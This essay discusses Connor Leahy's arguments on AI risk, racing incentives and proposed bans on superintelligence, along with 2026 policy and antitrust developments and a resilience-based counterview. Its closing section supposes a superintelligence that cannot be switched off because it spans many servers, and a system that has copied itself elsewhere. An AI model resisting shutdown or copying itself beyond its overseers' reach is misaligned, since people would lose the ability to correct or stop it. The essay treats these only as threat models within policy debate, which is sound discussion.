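Leahy doesn't expect greater intelligence to bring better values, because he defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems and achieve goals, whatever the goals are. Even if moral truths exist and a more intelligent mind would find them, as a philosopher might argue, it might still not care about them.

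A better reply is that language models learn from human writing, which is full of human values, and are then trained further to behave well. Leahy told Everlast AI about a friend, a leading safety researcher, who has concluded that Anthropic's model Claude has true goodness in it and could safely run the world. Leahy treats this as "AI psychosis", but calling the friend deluded doesn't refute him. He may well be wrong, since good behaviour in a chat is weak evidence of how a system would behave with nobody left to restrain it.

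Even a kind superintelligence would not settle the question of who decides. Leahy told The Great Simplification in 2025 that he would not trust any person, group or even ethical principle with so much power. In November 2024 he said that whether to build AGI at all is a choice for humanity, and that making that choice on everyone's behalf is "morally evil or like very close to it". On Modern CTO in 2026 he applied this argument to people who see humanity as the caterpillar and AI as the butterfly. He would be glad to have his children succeed him, but he thinks nobody yet knows what kind of machine people could rightly accept as a successor.

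Leahy thinks the people building AI owe it to everyone else to refuse, publicly, to join the race. In his view, incentives explain why people race but don't excuse them, unless resisting would get them shot or starved. In 2024 he said that if he were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, he would go to the president, unions and newspapers and shout for help until someone stopped all the companies at once.

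But Leahy's favourite historical parallel is wrong. He told Docker that scientists at Los Alamos tested the first atomic bomb while believing there was a 30 percent chance that it would set fire to the atmosphere. Hans Bethe had calculated during the war that this wouldn't happen, and the physicists went ahead because they thought the danger was negligible. If anything, their example suggests that AI companies might owe the public a convincing calculation before the test.

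The strongest objection to Leahy's view of consent is that delaying AI also affects people who never agreed to the delay. Leahy himself first wanted to build AGI, at 16 or 17, to cure diseases. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would be worth it for people now living if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. That is a small reduction for anyone who takes the risk seriously, but a delay that merely postpones the same danger doesn't achieve it.

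### From regulation to a ban

Leahy changed his mind about governments quite quickly. By June 2023, according to the Bankless summary, he was calling government regulation the easiest and most effective way to buy time. In November 2024 he said that no private corporation should build AGI in the foreseeable future, and recommended *A Narrow Path*, a set of policies from ControlAI. By 2026 he was working at ControlAI and wanted to "criminalize the creation of superintelligence", with an international agreement under which America and China could verify each other's compliance.

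A machine-written profile published with the transcript of The Jim Rutt Show reports that in April 2026 Leahy went further and proposed punishing the intent to build superintelligence, as the law punishes attempted murder. It also reports ControlAI's estimate that $50 million would buy a 10 percent chance of a worldwide ban and $500 million a 40 percent chance. These figures are best read as guesses, since there is no track record of banning superintelligence from which to calculate them.

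The hardest part is defining what the law would forbid. ControlAI borrows a definition from a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, although the bill itself did not ban superintelligence. Leahy paraphrased the definition as autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the US government. He admits that this is broad and compares developers to drivers in thick fog who know there is a cliff somewhere. The comparison supports caution, but a criminal court has to determine exactly what is illegal. Developers need to know whether a model is legal before they train it, and under this definition they might find out only afterwards.

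Lawmakers could instead limit something measurable, such as the computing power used in training. According to the profile, Leahy dismisses hardware controls as a "streetlight effect", which means searching where it is easiest to look rather than where the thing is. He told Docker in 2024 that he knew of no law of nature that would stop a laptop from running a human-level AI, given a good enough algorithm. If so, inspectors could not enforce a ban forever. But he expects the first such systems to be clumsy and to need vast resources, which would make them visible, so a ban might last long enough to be useful.

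Governments have turned out to be more capable than Leahy feared in 2023. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. Some technologists had defended one of them, Fable, by arguing that every model has the same weakness and nobody can fix it. Leahy mocked them on Modern CTO, because he saw this as a reason to keep Fable off the market. The episode shows that a government can stop an American product almost overnight, but stopping secret research, or research in China, is much harder.

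### The incentive account in 2026

If incentives drive the race, companies should keep spending even while their leaders say they are worried, and they have. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported Bloomberg's count of future spending by five companies. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026) gave 2026 plans for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta that add up to about $740 billion. The four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). This spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so they are betting on future profits, though it isn't possible to tell from the spending alone how much of that bet is faith.

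In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. Axios (December 2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. The payoff table predicts this, since companies that would fall behind if they slowed down alone should welcome a rule that slows them all. It fits less well with Leahy's claim in 2024 that no corporation really wants regulation and that AI companies were stalling for time as tobacco companies had done. Amodei (November 2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, even proposed that the government should be able to block risky training, and that labs should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

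David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Large labs can afford compulsory testing more easily than small ones. But the waiting period would mainly delay the leading labs, so it would be an odd request from a lab that only wanted to stay ahead. Amodei has now done some of what Leahy told him to, though he opposes a general pause and Leahy would presumably consider 90 days far too short.

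Companies that try to slow down together also risk breaking the law. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) covers a suit that chatbot subscribers filed against the four companies on 18 September. They allege that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Antitrust law exists to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less, and it would punish the companies for reaching the best square in the table by private agreement.

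That complicates Leahy's 2023 idea that laboratories were the easiest place to coordinate. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Legislation avoids much of the difficulty, because companies that obey the same law don't need to make agreements with each other. American courts also generally protect rivals who jointly lobby for a law.

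### The case for resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that the speed of the race will decide so much. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They mainly recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence.

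Their disagreement with Leahy is partly about bottlenecks. He said on The Great Simplification that an AI as good as the best scientist, running a thousand times faster, could do two years of research in a day. But if AI speeds up 90 percent of a project a thousandfold and people do the other 10 percent at their usual pace, the whole project goes only about ten times faster. If people's share falls to 1 percent, it goes about 90 times faster. The human share will probably stay large for years in hospitals and courts, but it could shrink quickly in AI research, which is mostly software.

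Slow adoption would also give people time to notice harm and respond, as the makers of Tylenol did. Leahy would reply that a superintelligence doesn't have to wait for anyone to adopt it. He told Everlast AI that switching one off would be like trying to pull the plug on Google, because it would be spread over many servers and making a fortune for a company whose lawyers would fight to keep it running. Kapoor and colleagues want to fix institutional problems like that company's reluctance, and a legal duty to be able to shut a system down, with regular drills, would be useful whichever view is right. It would do little against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere, so the case for a ban depends on whether such a system could appear before the defences are ready. One of the better indicators to watch is the share of AI research that still needs people.
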